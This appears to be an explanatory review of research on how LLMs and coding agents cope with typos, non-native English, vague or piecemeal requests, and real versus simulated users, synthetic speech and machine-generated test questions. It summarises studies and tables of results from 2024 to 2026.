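LLMs learn from web text full of misspellings, slang and unfinished sentences, so hastily typed messages generally cause them fewer problems than they caused earlier reading and translation systems. Occasional typing errors only slightly reduce the strongest models' performance, and coding agents do about as well on casual wording as on formal wording. Performance drops more when a request omits something the answer depends on. Developers' requests to coding agents usually lack such details, which benchmark prompts usually supply.

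A single message can combine misspellings, a chatty style and missing details, so a low score on real messages does not show which of these lowered it. Many researchers have therefore altered benchmark questions one thing at a time, so that each original and its altered version form a paired test.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a program that imitates typing slips on the keyboards of twelve languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one or swaps two that are next to each other in a word. It swaps only letters that a touch typist types with different hands, since these slips often happen when the hands get out of step. The chance of an error in a word is proportional to the square root of its length,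 so a sixteen-letter word is twice as likely to get one as a four-letter word. The program leaves numbers alone, because a changed number in a maths problem would change the answer.

To check whether the errors looked human, the researchers asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences. Half contained MulTypo's errors, and half contained similar errors from a simpler program that didn't account for keyboard layout. On average, English speakers found 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with about 5 of the other 15. Arabic speakers found MulTypo's sentences no more natural than the simpler program's.

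The researchers then tested 18 openly available models with up to 13 billion weights. Among the Gemma models adapted to follow instructions, one typing error for every ten words lowered the average score of the smallest by 9.9% and the largest by 3.7%. Size helped less clearly in the Qwen family, where the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. Scores on natural language inference, the task in SNLI, barely fell at this error rate. Mathematics scores fell more, perhaps because one misread word early in a problem can spoil every later step. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised some models' scores but did not reduce the loss from typing errors.

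The loss also varied by language. Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 10.0% in Hindi, but 3.3% in French. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. The pattern has exceptions. Qwen lost slightly more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%), although Gemma's English score rose a little and its Russian score fell by 11.9%.

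Belinkov and Bisk's translation tests showed that artificial spelling errors can be a poor substitute for real ones. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison by inserting misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history into the same questions. The table shows a four-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on school mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Error rate | Random errors | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo errors |
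|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

MulTypo's errors did about as much harm as those from Wikipedia at the lowest rate, but much less at higher rates. Some of the Wikipedia edits, though, replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which could make a problem unanswerable for anyone. The 10% row is the most relevant to ordinary typing, since few people make an error in most of their words. None of these tests covers phones, where autocorrect can turn a misspelt word into the wrong word.

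### Beginners' English

Many people write to chatbots in English as a second language and make typing errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. One program rewrote benchmark questions in beginners' English, with simpler words and grammatical mistakes typical of speakers of eight other languages. A second program, MulTypo, then added typing errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the four models tested scored as follows, with scores for beginners' English averaged over the eight languages.

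| | Standard English | Standard English, 10% typing errors | Beginners' English | Beginners' English, 10% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 48.6% | 47.6% |

The two small models both scored 69.2% on the original MMLU questions, but light typing errors lowered Qwen's score by less than one point and Llama's by more than ten. A developer choosing between them by their original scores could not have foreseen this difference. The two large models lost only 0.8 and 2.0 points.

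Rewriting exam questions in beginners' English lowered every model's score by 12 to 21 points. This drop may not measure how well chatbots understand learners, because the rewriting may remove technical terms that the answer depends on. The results for school mathematics also suggest a problem with the rewritten questions. Heavy typing errors there lowered the strongest models' scores by 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' by 18 to 19, as one would expect if stronger models read damaged text better. The rewriting lowered all four models' scores by about the same amount, 19 to 22 points, possibly because it made a fixed share of the problems unclear or changed their meaning. Having people answer the rewritten questions would test this.

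Learners also rarely have to put someone else's exam question into simple English. They write their own questions, where they can use words they know or paste in a passage they don't understand. So the result is better evidence about translated exam questions than about learners' ordinary requests.

The effects of the two kinds of error often overlapped. Llama's MMLU score fell 20.6 points with beginners' English, 19.1 with typing errors at the highest rate, and 26.9 with both, which is less than the sum of 39.7. A question that the model already gets wrong because of its grammar can't lower the score again because of its spelling. But in open-ended conversations, which Liu and colleagues scored with another LLM, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lost more from the combination than the sum of the separate losses.

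### Errors in the instruction

A request to a chatbot often consists of an instruction and material to work on, such as a text to translate. Zhao's group put typing errors in the material and left the instructions clean. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) instead altered the wording of the instruction in four prompts from a 2024 translation competition, leaving the text and the names of the languages intact. Six LLMs then translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

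The researchers imitated several kinds of writer, including learners who spell words as they sound, beginners with a small vocabulary, and people who write "pls" and skip the grammar. They measured how consistently, rather than how much, translation scores fell as a prompt moved further from the original. The correlation, where 1 is a perfectly steady fall, was 0.75 for phonetic spelling, 0.49 for a mixture of common spelling mistakes, and only 0.18 for beginners' phrasing. One of the four original prompts worked better after the researchers simplified its wording. The choice among those four prompts affected the scores more than most realistic errors did.

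The researchers read the outputs and found that the translations often stayed much the same. The scores fell because the models added "here is your translation", repeated the source text or tried to correct the prompt. The models also answered in the wrong language more often as the prompt contained more errors. For GPT-4o-mini, however, lower scores more often reflected a worse translation. The models could sometimes translate correctly even when people could no longer read the instruction, presumably because two language names and a passage of text are enough to suggest the task.

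A person can ignore an unnecessary introduction to a translation, but a program that expects only the translation may fail on it. If the request was for Ukrainian, an answer in Russian is wrong for both the person and the program.

Liu's group also found that typing errors made models worse at following instructions. At the highest typing-error rate, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether replies obey explicit instructions such as word limits. The same errors lowered DeepSeek's score by 19 points, while beginners' English lowered it by less than one point. A model can easily infer a garbled instruction to translate from the rest of the request, but not a garbled word limit.

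### Tone and medical advice

Wording can also affect a model's decision when the facts stay the same. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages to LLMs but kept the medical content. The nine kinds of change included typos, extra blank space, hesitant phrasing and dramatic language. The models became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home.

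This failure is more serious than an unwanted sentence before a translation, because a patient cannot know that a more confident message would have produced different advice. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, so the size of the effect may have changed. It still shows why a small average loss on multiple-choice questions does not prove that style is harmless. Medical advice often involves a close choice between waiting and seeing a doctor, and a slight influence can change that choice.

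### What developers leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask coding agents to do. They took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and agents. They then removed small talk, text from other programs and anything that was not a programming task, which left 718 requests. They compared these with the GitHub issues behind 1,229 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

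An LLM sorted the contents of each request by type. For a bug, the types were the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behaviour, details of the user's computer and software, and anything else, such as a link or date. For a new feature, they were the feature, the reason for wanting it, and anything else.

In 88% of the real requests, the developer gave only the problem or the feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks gave so little information. The real requests were also mostly casual (87%), while the benchmark tasks were mostly formal (94%). The difference in information is partly due to the setting. Somebody who posts an issue on a public project is writing to strangers, while a developer using an agent is working on code the agent can also read, and may have stored standing instructions in the project.

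Kim and colleagues then made realistic versions of the benchmark tasks. They chose tasks whose descriptions contained every type of information, so that they could remove each in turn. An LLM divided the descriptions into these types and rewrote them in the casual style of the real requests, keeping code and error messages unchanged. After checks by people and a second LLM, 381 tasks remained, about half bugs and half new features. For the main test, the researchers reduced each task to the problem statement, alone or with extras, in the proportions they had found in SWE-chat.

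The code to change and the hidden tests stayed the same, so this paired test measures only the effect of changing the request. Seven models attempted each version three times.

| | Solved, original | Solved, realistic | Change on bugs, points | Change on features, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
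| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The models lost 6.4 points on average, or about one in seven of the tasks they had solved before. Most models also took slightly more steps and cost about 6% more per task, so extra searching through the code did not make up for the missing information. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. That lead is too small to call MiMo better, but it cost 6.5 cents per task compared with Qwen's 16.1, so a buyer who relied on the original scores might have paid more than twice as much for no measurable benefit.

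### Style against content

With four of the models, Kim and colleagues changed the style first and then removed the information step by step. This shows how much each change contributes to the total loss when the original description is reduced to a bare statement of the problem or feature. The figures are average changes in percentage points.

| | Bugs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Casual style, all information kept | 0.0 | −1.8 |
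| Extras, computer details and steps to reproduce removed (for features, extras only) | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Desired behaviour removed (for features, the reason for wanting them) | −8.0 | −3.4 |
| Total | −9.8 | −4.5 |

For bugs, the loss came almost entirely from missing information, and about four-fifths of the loss came from leaving out the desired behaviour. All four models did significantly worse without it. For feature requests, the 1.8-point loss from style could be chance, and only one of the four models did significantly worse when the reason for the feature was missing. A feature request already describes what the developer wants, which may be why removing the reason does less harm.

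The order in which details were removed could have affected these figures, since the steps to reproduce a fault might matter more once the description of the desired behaviour is gone. Kim and colleagues tried other combinations and found that stating the desired behaviour and the reason for a feature still helped. Agents also scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher on bug reports that included the desired behaviour than on reports that included links and other extras instead. Adding text to a request therefore helps only if it gives the agent information it would otherwise have to guess. Only about 5% of the real requests contained either of the two most useful kinds of information.

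The style result is based on an LLM's imitation of casual writing. An LLM can replace "The function raises an exception" with "this crashes", but a real developer might write "same problem as yesterday" or misname the function. The rewriting instructions also required the LLM to keep technical details unchanged, so the test did not cover requests with miscopied error messages.

### Whether a vague request has one right answer

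A developer who writes only that a program crashes on an empty file has not said whether it should show an error or return an empty result. The hidden tests may accept only one. So some of the 8-point loss from removing the desired behaviour may come from requests that can't be scored fairly, rather than from poor reasoning.

This problem already existed in the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues took their tasks from. In its February 2026 review of 138 often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that required the solution to be written in a particular way. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a code change that fixed three issues, but the task description covered only one, and models that fixed that issue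 failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and software engineers identified 249. Some of these tasks had descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforced, and nobody could reasonably have inferred them.

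The reviewers distinguished these from ordinary ambiguity, which an agent can often resolve by reading nearby code. If every similar function in a project returns an empty list for an empty file, the new one probably should too. The distinction is useful for short requests in general, because an agent that misses the project's usual practice has made an error, while one that guesses wrong between two equally plausible designs needed to ask. Having developers attempt the short and full versions of the same tasks would show how many of the RealSWE failures are of each kind.

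The faulty tasks bias the 6.4-point figure in opposite directions. A task that no agent can pass in either version adds nothing to the difference, so the loss on sound tasks would be larger. But removing information also leaves some tasks with no single right answer, and counting those as failures exaggerates the harm to users.

Models' memory of published fixes may hide another part of the loss. OpenAI found that every model it tested had seen some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible from their descriptions. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled an option added in a later version of the software. An agent that remembers a published fix needs fewer details in the request, so short requests about private code may cause a larger loss than RealSWE measured. Contamination seems to be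 rarer in SWE-Bench Pro.

Kim and colleagues also left out the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, and allowed only one message per task. A developer at work would see the wrong fix and explain what they wanted. The failure rate on first requests therefore measures how often the developer has to step in, not how often the work ultimately fails.

### Details given over several turns

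Supplying the missing details later does not always restore a model's performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided complete benchmark instructions into pieces. A simulated user gave the model one piece per turn, so by the end the model had all the information it would have received in a single message. The tasks included programming, mathematics and summarising documents.

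Across 15 models, the average score was 39% lower when the information came in pieces over several turns. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they scored about 95% as high as on the original instructions, so the loss came mainly from spreading the information out, not from rewording it.

When instructions were scattered across a conversation, the models often attempted a full answer too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and kept those assumptions even when the next detail contradicted them. Their best results fell much less than their consistency did, so a model that solved a task in one conversation might fail at it in the next. Users may therefore get better results by starting again with a single complete message than by adding another correction.

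The experiment is harsher than some real conversations, because another model supplied the pieces in a fixed style and many benchmark tasks cannot be scored until every detail is present. A person may accept a partial answer or choose the next detail in response to the model's mistake. Still, the comparison shows that a high score on complete instructions is weak evidence of how well a model will do when a user gives it the same facts gradually.

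### Facts that a professional has already selected

In law and medicine, users often can't add missing details because they don't know which details matter. Lou and Shin argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) that legal benchmarks present facts that an expert has already selected and put in order. A tenant without a lawyer has to do that work before the model can apply any law.

In a survey, US federal court officials said that people without lawyers often omitted important information or buried it in a long story. In another study, members of the public and trained lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The members of the public were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, although quality varied within both groups.

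Lou and Shin also ran a test on 100 multiple-choice law questions. They added sentences describing pleasant scenery around each question or between its parts. Accuracy generally fell, as it did when they added typing errors. Scenery should be easy to ignore because it has nothing to do with law, so irrelevant facts about the dispute itself might do more harm. The test covered only three small, older OpenAI models, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points can easily be chance. It also did not test missing facts, which are probably the harder problem, since a model can search a long story for a relevant date but cannot find one that the tenant never mentioned.

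### Medical advice with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, to measure what happens when members of the public have to choose which facts to give a chatbot. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them descriptions of medical problems to imagine as their own. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a sudden bleed around the brain, gallstones and a common cold, and revised each one until they agreed on the right response, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

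The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose one of the five responses and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The scenarios included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what to tell the model.

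The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition was named, from that test through to the participants' final answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

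On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, a drop of 26 points. Participants' answers included one less often still, by at least another 34 points. Most of the total drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so poor questions explain less than half of it.

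Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant later mentioned more symptoms, sometimes in response to a question from the model. In the other nine, the participant never supplied the missing information. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to suggest other possibilities. One participant deliberately held back information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

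Bad replies from the models also contributed to the missed conditions. In two of the conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on one term that was not central to the problem. One model recommended an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The 26 points cannot be divided precisely between missing information and bad replies, because there are only 30 conversations and some contain more than one fault.

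The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. When a model mentions gallstones and indigestion in the same tone, the user has to choose between them, though they are poorly equipped to do so. Two participants explained their decisions partly by how confident or human the model seemed.

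The scoring probably exaggerates this last loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if at least one listed condition was relevant, and wrong guesses were not penalised. This favours long lists, and participants gave shorter ones than the models did. A person who heard two suggestions and, out of reasonable caution, repeated only the more likely one could be marked wrong.

The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, which matters more to a patient than naming the condition. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. For Llama 3, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

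People using the chatbots chose the right response about as often as the control group, who used their usual sources, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time, the control group succeeded a little under half the time. Searching for information may have encouraged people to compare several explanations, but the trial did not test why the control group did better.

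The models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave the right answer. An exam question resembles the full scenario that the researchers gave directly to the models, because somebody has already collected the symptoms and asks for one answer. LLMs playing the patients also did better than the participants, and their results poorly predicted the participants' results.

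The participants were not ill, which limits the comparison with real use. They could reread a written description of their symptoms, whereas a patient may forget when a pain began. But a patient can answer questions that the description doesn't cover, and has more reason to keep asking their own. The scenarios described fairly common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models score higher on medical tests and may ask better questions, which could recover some of the 26 points lost before a relevant condition came up. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether such improvements will help users. More medical knowledge alone would do little for the participants who saw a relevant condition in the conversation but left it out of their answer.

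## Test questions, voices and users generated by machines, 2024–2026

In the British medical trial, LLMs that played the patients did better with the chatbots than the human participants did. Many other tests now also use machines in place of people. An LLM may write the questions, a speech synthesiser may read them aloud, or an LLM may play the person in the conversation, in which case it is called a simulated user.

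Evaluators use machine-generated tests partly because human ones are expensive and slow to collect. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) point out in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* that people take a long time to write problems hard enough for current models, and that benchmark makers are running out of public exams to use. A generated test can also be replaced before its answers end up in training data. Recorded speech is expensive too, requires the speakers' consent and is scarce in most languages. With a synthesiser, an evaluator can produce the same sentence in ten voices or add a chosen amount of noise. Conversations are the most expensive to collect because people have to talk to every new version of an agent, whereas a simulated user is always available.

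All this is only useful if a system reacts to the generated input much as it would to a person's.

### Reading questions written by an LLM

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) compared two human-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, with new versions they generated using GPT-4 Turbo. Both tests use passages from Wikipedia. DROP's questions require counting, comparing or arithmetic, and CondaQA's ask about the consequences of a negated statement.

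CondaQA also has edited versions of each passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too, so the right answer changes from yes to no. A model that answers every version correctly is unlikely to be relying on a shortcut. On the human-written test, people got all versions of a passage right 81.6% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so 45.9% of the time.

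Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that human writers had received, and it produced mostly invalid questions. They rewrote the prompts several times, led the model through the task in steps, and had it write eight questions per passage. They then used LLM-based filters to pick the first question that met the guidelines. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The best method differed between the two tests, as a list of the kinds of reasoning to cover helped with DROP but sharply lowered validity on CondaQA.

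When language researchers compared edits without regard to difficulty, they generally preferred the generated ones, which followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated tests were easier for LLMs, and the models ranked in a different order on the human-written ones. A benchmark maker who checked only whether the items were valid would therefore have chosen the easier test. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits were both preferred and easier because they were simpler, and a simple edit is easier to get right and to answer questions about.

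Some of the difference on DROP may arise because its makers accepted only questions that an older reading model could not answer, a step that Gill and colleagues did not repeat. The original questions are also curated, so the comparison shows that an LLM is an imperfect replacement for a benchmark writer but gives little evidence about the questions people ask for their own purposes.

Patel and colleagues' method, CHASE, has an LLM write a hard problem by starting with a simple one and building on its answer. If the model instead invented a complicated problem and then solved it to produce the answer key, the problem would by definition be one that it could solve. Suppose the first answer in CHASE is that Jack has 4 pens. The model adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack and asks how many she has. The text never gives the number 4, so a solver has to work out how many pens Jack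 has before getting to Jill's 12. Each repetition adds a step. Several other models solve every new step separately, and the program discards the step if any of them disagrees with the key.

For questions about documents, CHASE spreads the parts of the answer over several generated texts and adds similar but irrelevant material. A model answering a student who asks how to refuse a rent increase might have to ignore a passage on raising a subtenant's rent. The best of 15 models answered about 40% to 60% of the problems correctly, and models with similar scores on older benchmarks had very different scores on CHASE.

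CHASE shows that generated questions can be difficult. Their difficulty comes from the number of steps and the amount of text, while every step in the mathematics problems is clear enough for all the checking models to agree on the answer. The requests that developers send to coding agents are difficult because they are short and leave out what the developer wants. A model's score on CHASE therefore might not predict its score on such requests, even if both scores were equally low.

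### Bringing a synthetic voice closer to a real one

Speech allows a stricter comparison, because a synthesiser can read the same words a person read. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) took 507 Turkish recordings of read sentences from Common Voice and made synthetic copies of each, changing one property at a time to bring the copy closer to the original.

The first copy used one of the synthesiser's built-in voices, and the second used the built-in voice closest in pitch to the speaker's. The third used a clone, a synthetic voice modelled on a different recording of the same person. The next step added the recording's channel, meaning its tonal balance, background noise, loudness and file compression, and the last step matched the speaking rate.

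Tuncer and colleagues ran six speech recognisers on every version. They measured whether the recognisers had trouble with the same sentences in the copy as in the original, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order of difficulty. They also calculated how many real recordings each synthetic set was worth. This is the number n for which

average of |WER on n random real recordings − WER on all real recordings| = |WER on the synthetic set − WER on all real recordings|

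If ten random recordings typically miss the full figure by six points, a synthetic set that also misses by six is worth ten recordings, no matter how many sentences it has. The results for the first synthesiser, XTTS, were:

| Version | Agreement on hard sentences | WER compared with real speech, points | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in voice | 0.38 | −5.7 | 9 |
| Built-in voice of similar pitch | 0.38 | −7.9 | 5 |
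| Built-in voice, real channel | 0.35 | −1.8 | 45 |
| Clone | 0.44 | +0.5 | 32 |
| Clone, real channel | 0.44 | +5.2 | 19 |
| Clone, real channel and speaking rate | 0.41 | +13.5 | 3 |
| The 507 real recordings | 1 | 0 | 251 |

(The real recordings are worth only 251 because the researchers chose them for having a second recording by the same speaker, not at random. The clone is worth less than its difference of 0.5 points suggests because some recognisers found it easier than real speech and others harder. The typical miss was 3.6 points.)

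The 507 sentences in a built-in voice were about as informative as nine real recordings. Which missing property mattered most depends on the purpose of the test. The speaker's voice had the most effect on which sentences were hard. Cloning it with XTTS raised agreement on this from 0.38 to 0.44, which could be chance, but clones from two other synthesisers raised it from 0.41 to 0.55 and from 0.50 to 0.62. The channel mainly changed the overall number of errors. Adding it helped when the synthetic speech was too easy and hurt when the speech was already hard enough. The built-in voice of Chatterbox, the second synthesiser, was about as informative as 56 real recordings without the channel and 26 with it.

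The third synthesiser, VoxCPM2, shows why one measure is not enough. Its clones resembled the speakers most closely and had the highest agreement on hard sentences, but the recognisers' WER on them was 10.2 points too low, so the whole set was worth only three recordings. Adding artificial noise to another easy voice made the average WER more realistic, which raised the set's worth from 4 recordings to between 31 and 39. However, the errors were in less realistic places, and agreement on hard sentences fell.

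The best combination, a Chatterbox clone with the real channel, was worth 122 recordings with six recognisers, with a margin from 49 to 239, and 70 with 19 recognisers. On VoxForge, a second Turkish collection, the same combination raised the equivalent number of recordings from 8 to 54.

These gains are large, but an evaluator needs real recordings to get them. The best combination differed between synthesisers, and Tuncer and colleagues recommend choosing it with a small sample of real speech, though they have not established how small. If the choice takes a hundred recordings, a synthetic set worth 70 to 122 recordings adds much less than it seems to. Even a perfect copy of these recordings would be read speech, on which recognisers make far fewer errors than on spontaneous speech.

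How natural a synthetic voice sounds is a separate question from how well it tests a speech recogniser. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, had 200 listeners rate 20 synthesisers, and the best one averaged 3.41 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.70 for real speech. Some developers report that listeners preferred their synthetic voices to recordings. Listeners rate clear, lively voices highly, but those same qualities may make the speech too easy to recognise.

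For some languages, researchers may have little choice but to use synthetic speech. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken question answering in 110 languages and dialects, and used recordings of people for 73 languages. For 19 Chinese dialects and regional accents, an LLM rewrote the text in local vocabulary and a synthesiser then read it in the local accent. Yang and colleagues defend this as a valid substitute because models' results on their data correlated at 0.83 with results on human recordings.

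That is fairly good evidence that the synthetic test separates strong models from weak ones. But the correlation doesn't show whether synthetic speech raises or lowers scores overall, because adding ten points to every model's score on synthetic speech wouldn't change it. The quality check may also have made the audio easier. Yang and colleagues ran speech recognisers on the synthetic recordings and replaced or removed any that were transcribed with too many errors. This catches faulty audio, but it can also remove good audio of an accent that recognisers handle badly.

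### Customers played by people and by LLMs

A simulated user can differ from a person in more ways than a synthetic voice can, because the simulation determines what the user writes and when the user stops. Two groups of researchers measured the difference between simulated users and people on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent can look up and change orders or flight bookings in a database, and must follow the company's rules. Normally an LLM plays the customer, working from a short description of what the customer wants. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state at the end.

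In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in place of a simulator. The 165 tasks, the checking program and the agent (GPT-5.2) stayed the same, and three people attempted each task. The researchers compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Differences in how people and simulators wrote may explain the gap. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant gave a name and postcode in three words, made the agent ask again, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it did not have the order number, and finished in three messages. Across all tasks,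 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%.

Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts describe behaviour: style, the amount of information given at a time, questions and expressions of doubt, and reactions when something goes wrong. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, the score is

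100 × 2 × (the smaller of the two values) / (simulator's value + people's value)

For GPT-4o's politeness, that gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the difference in success rate at each level, and averaged the differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The sixth part compares the ratings that people and LLMs gave the agent afterwards. The index is the unweighted average of the six parts.

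| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Amount of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

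People score below 100 because different groups of people also differ from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. (UserLM-8b, which learned from people's own messages, comes up again below.)

The index measures more than most benchmark makers need. GPT-4o's style was very unlike people's, yet its success rates were almost as close to people's as those of two human groups were to each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its success rates matched people's as well as other people's did. Someone who only needs to estimate how often an agent succeeds should therefore look at the success-rate part of the index rather than the average. Someone who trains an agent on simulated conversations has more reason to worry about style.

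The behavioural parts are also approximate, because a program counted words such as "frustrated" or "instead" anywhere in the conversation without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The researchers also kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which a researcher would have kept. If it tended to reject careless or confused participants, the real difference between people and simulators is larger than the one measured.

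Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not work well. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show doubt and frustration. Its politeness fell closer to that of people, but it expressed doubt in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of tau-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could raise the score by almost nine points just by changing the simulator.

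They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from zero to five. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%.

This difference is small, but the differences were larger when tasks were grouped by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with the simulator. On the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0% of them instead of 60%. The average difference over the six groups was 15.1 points.

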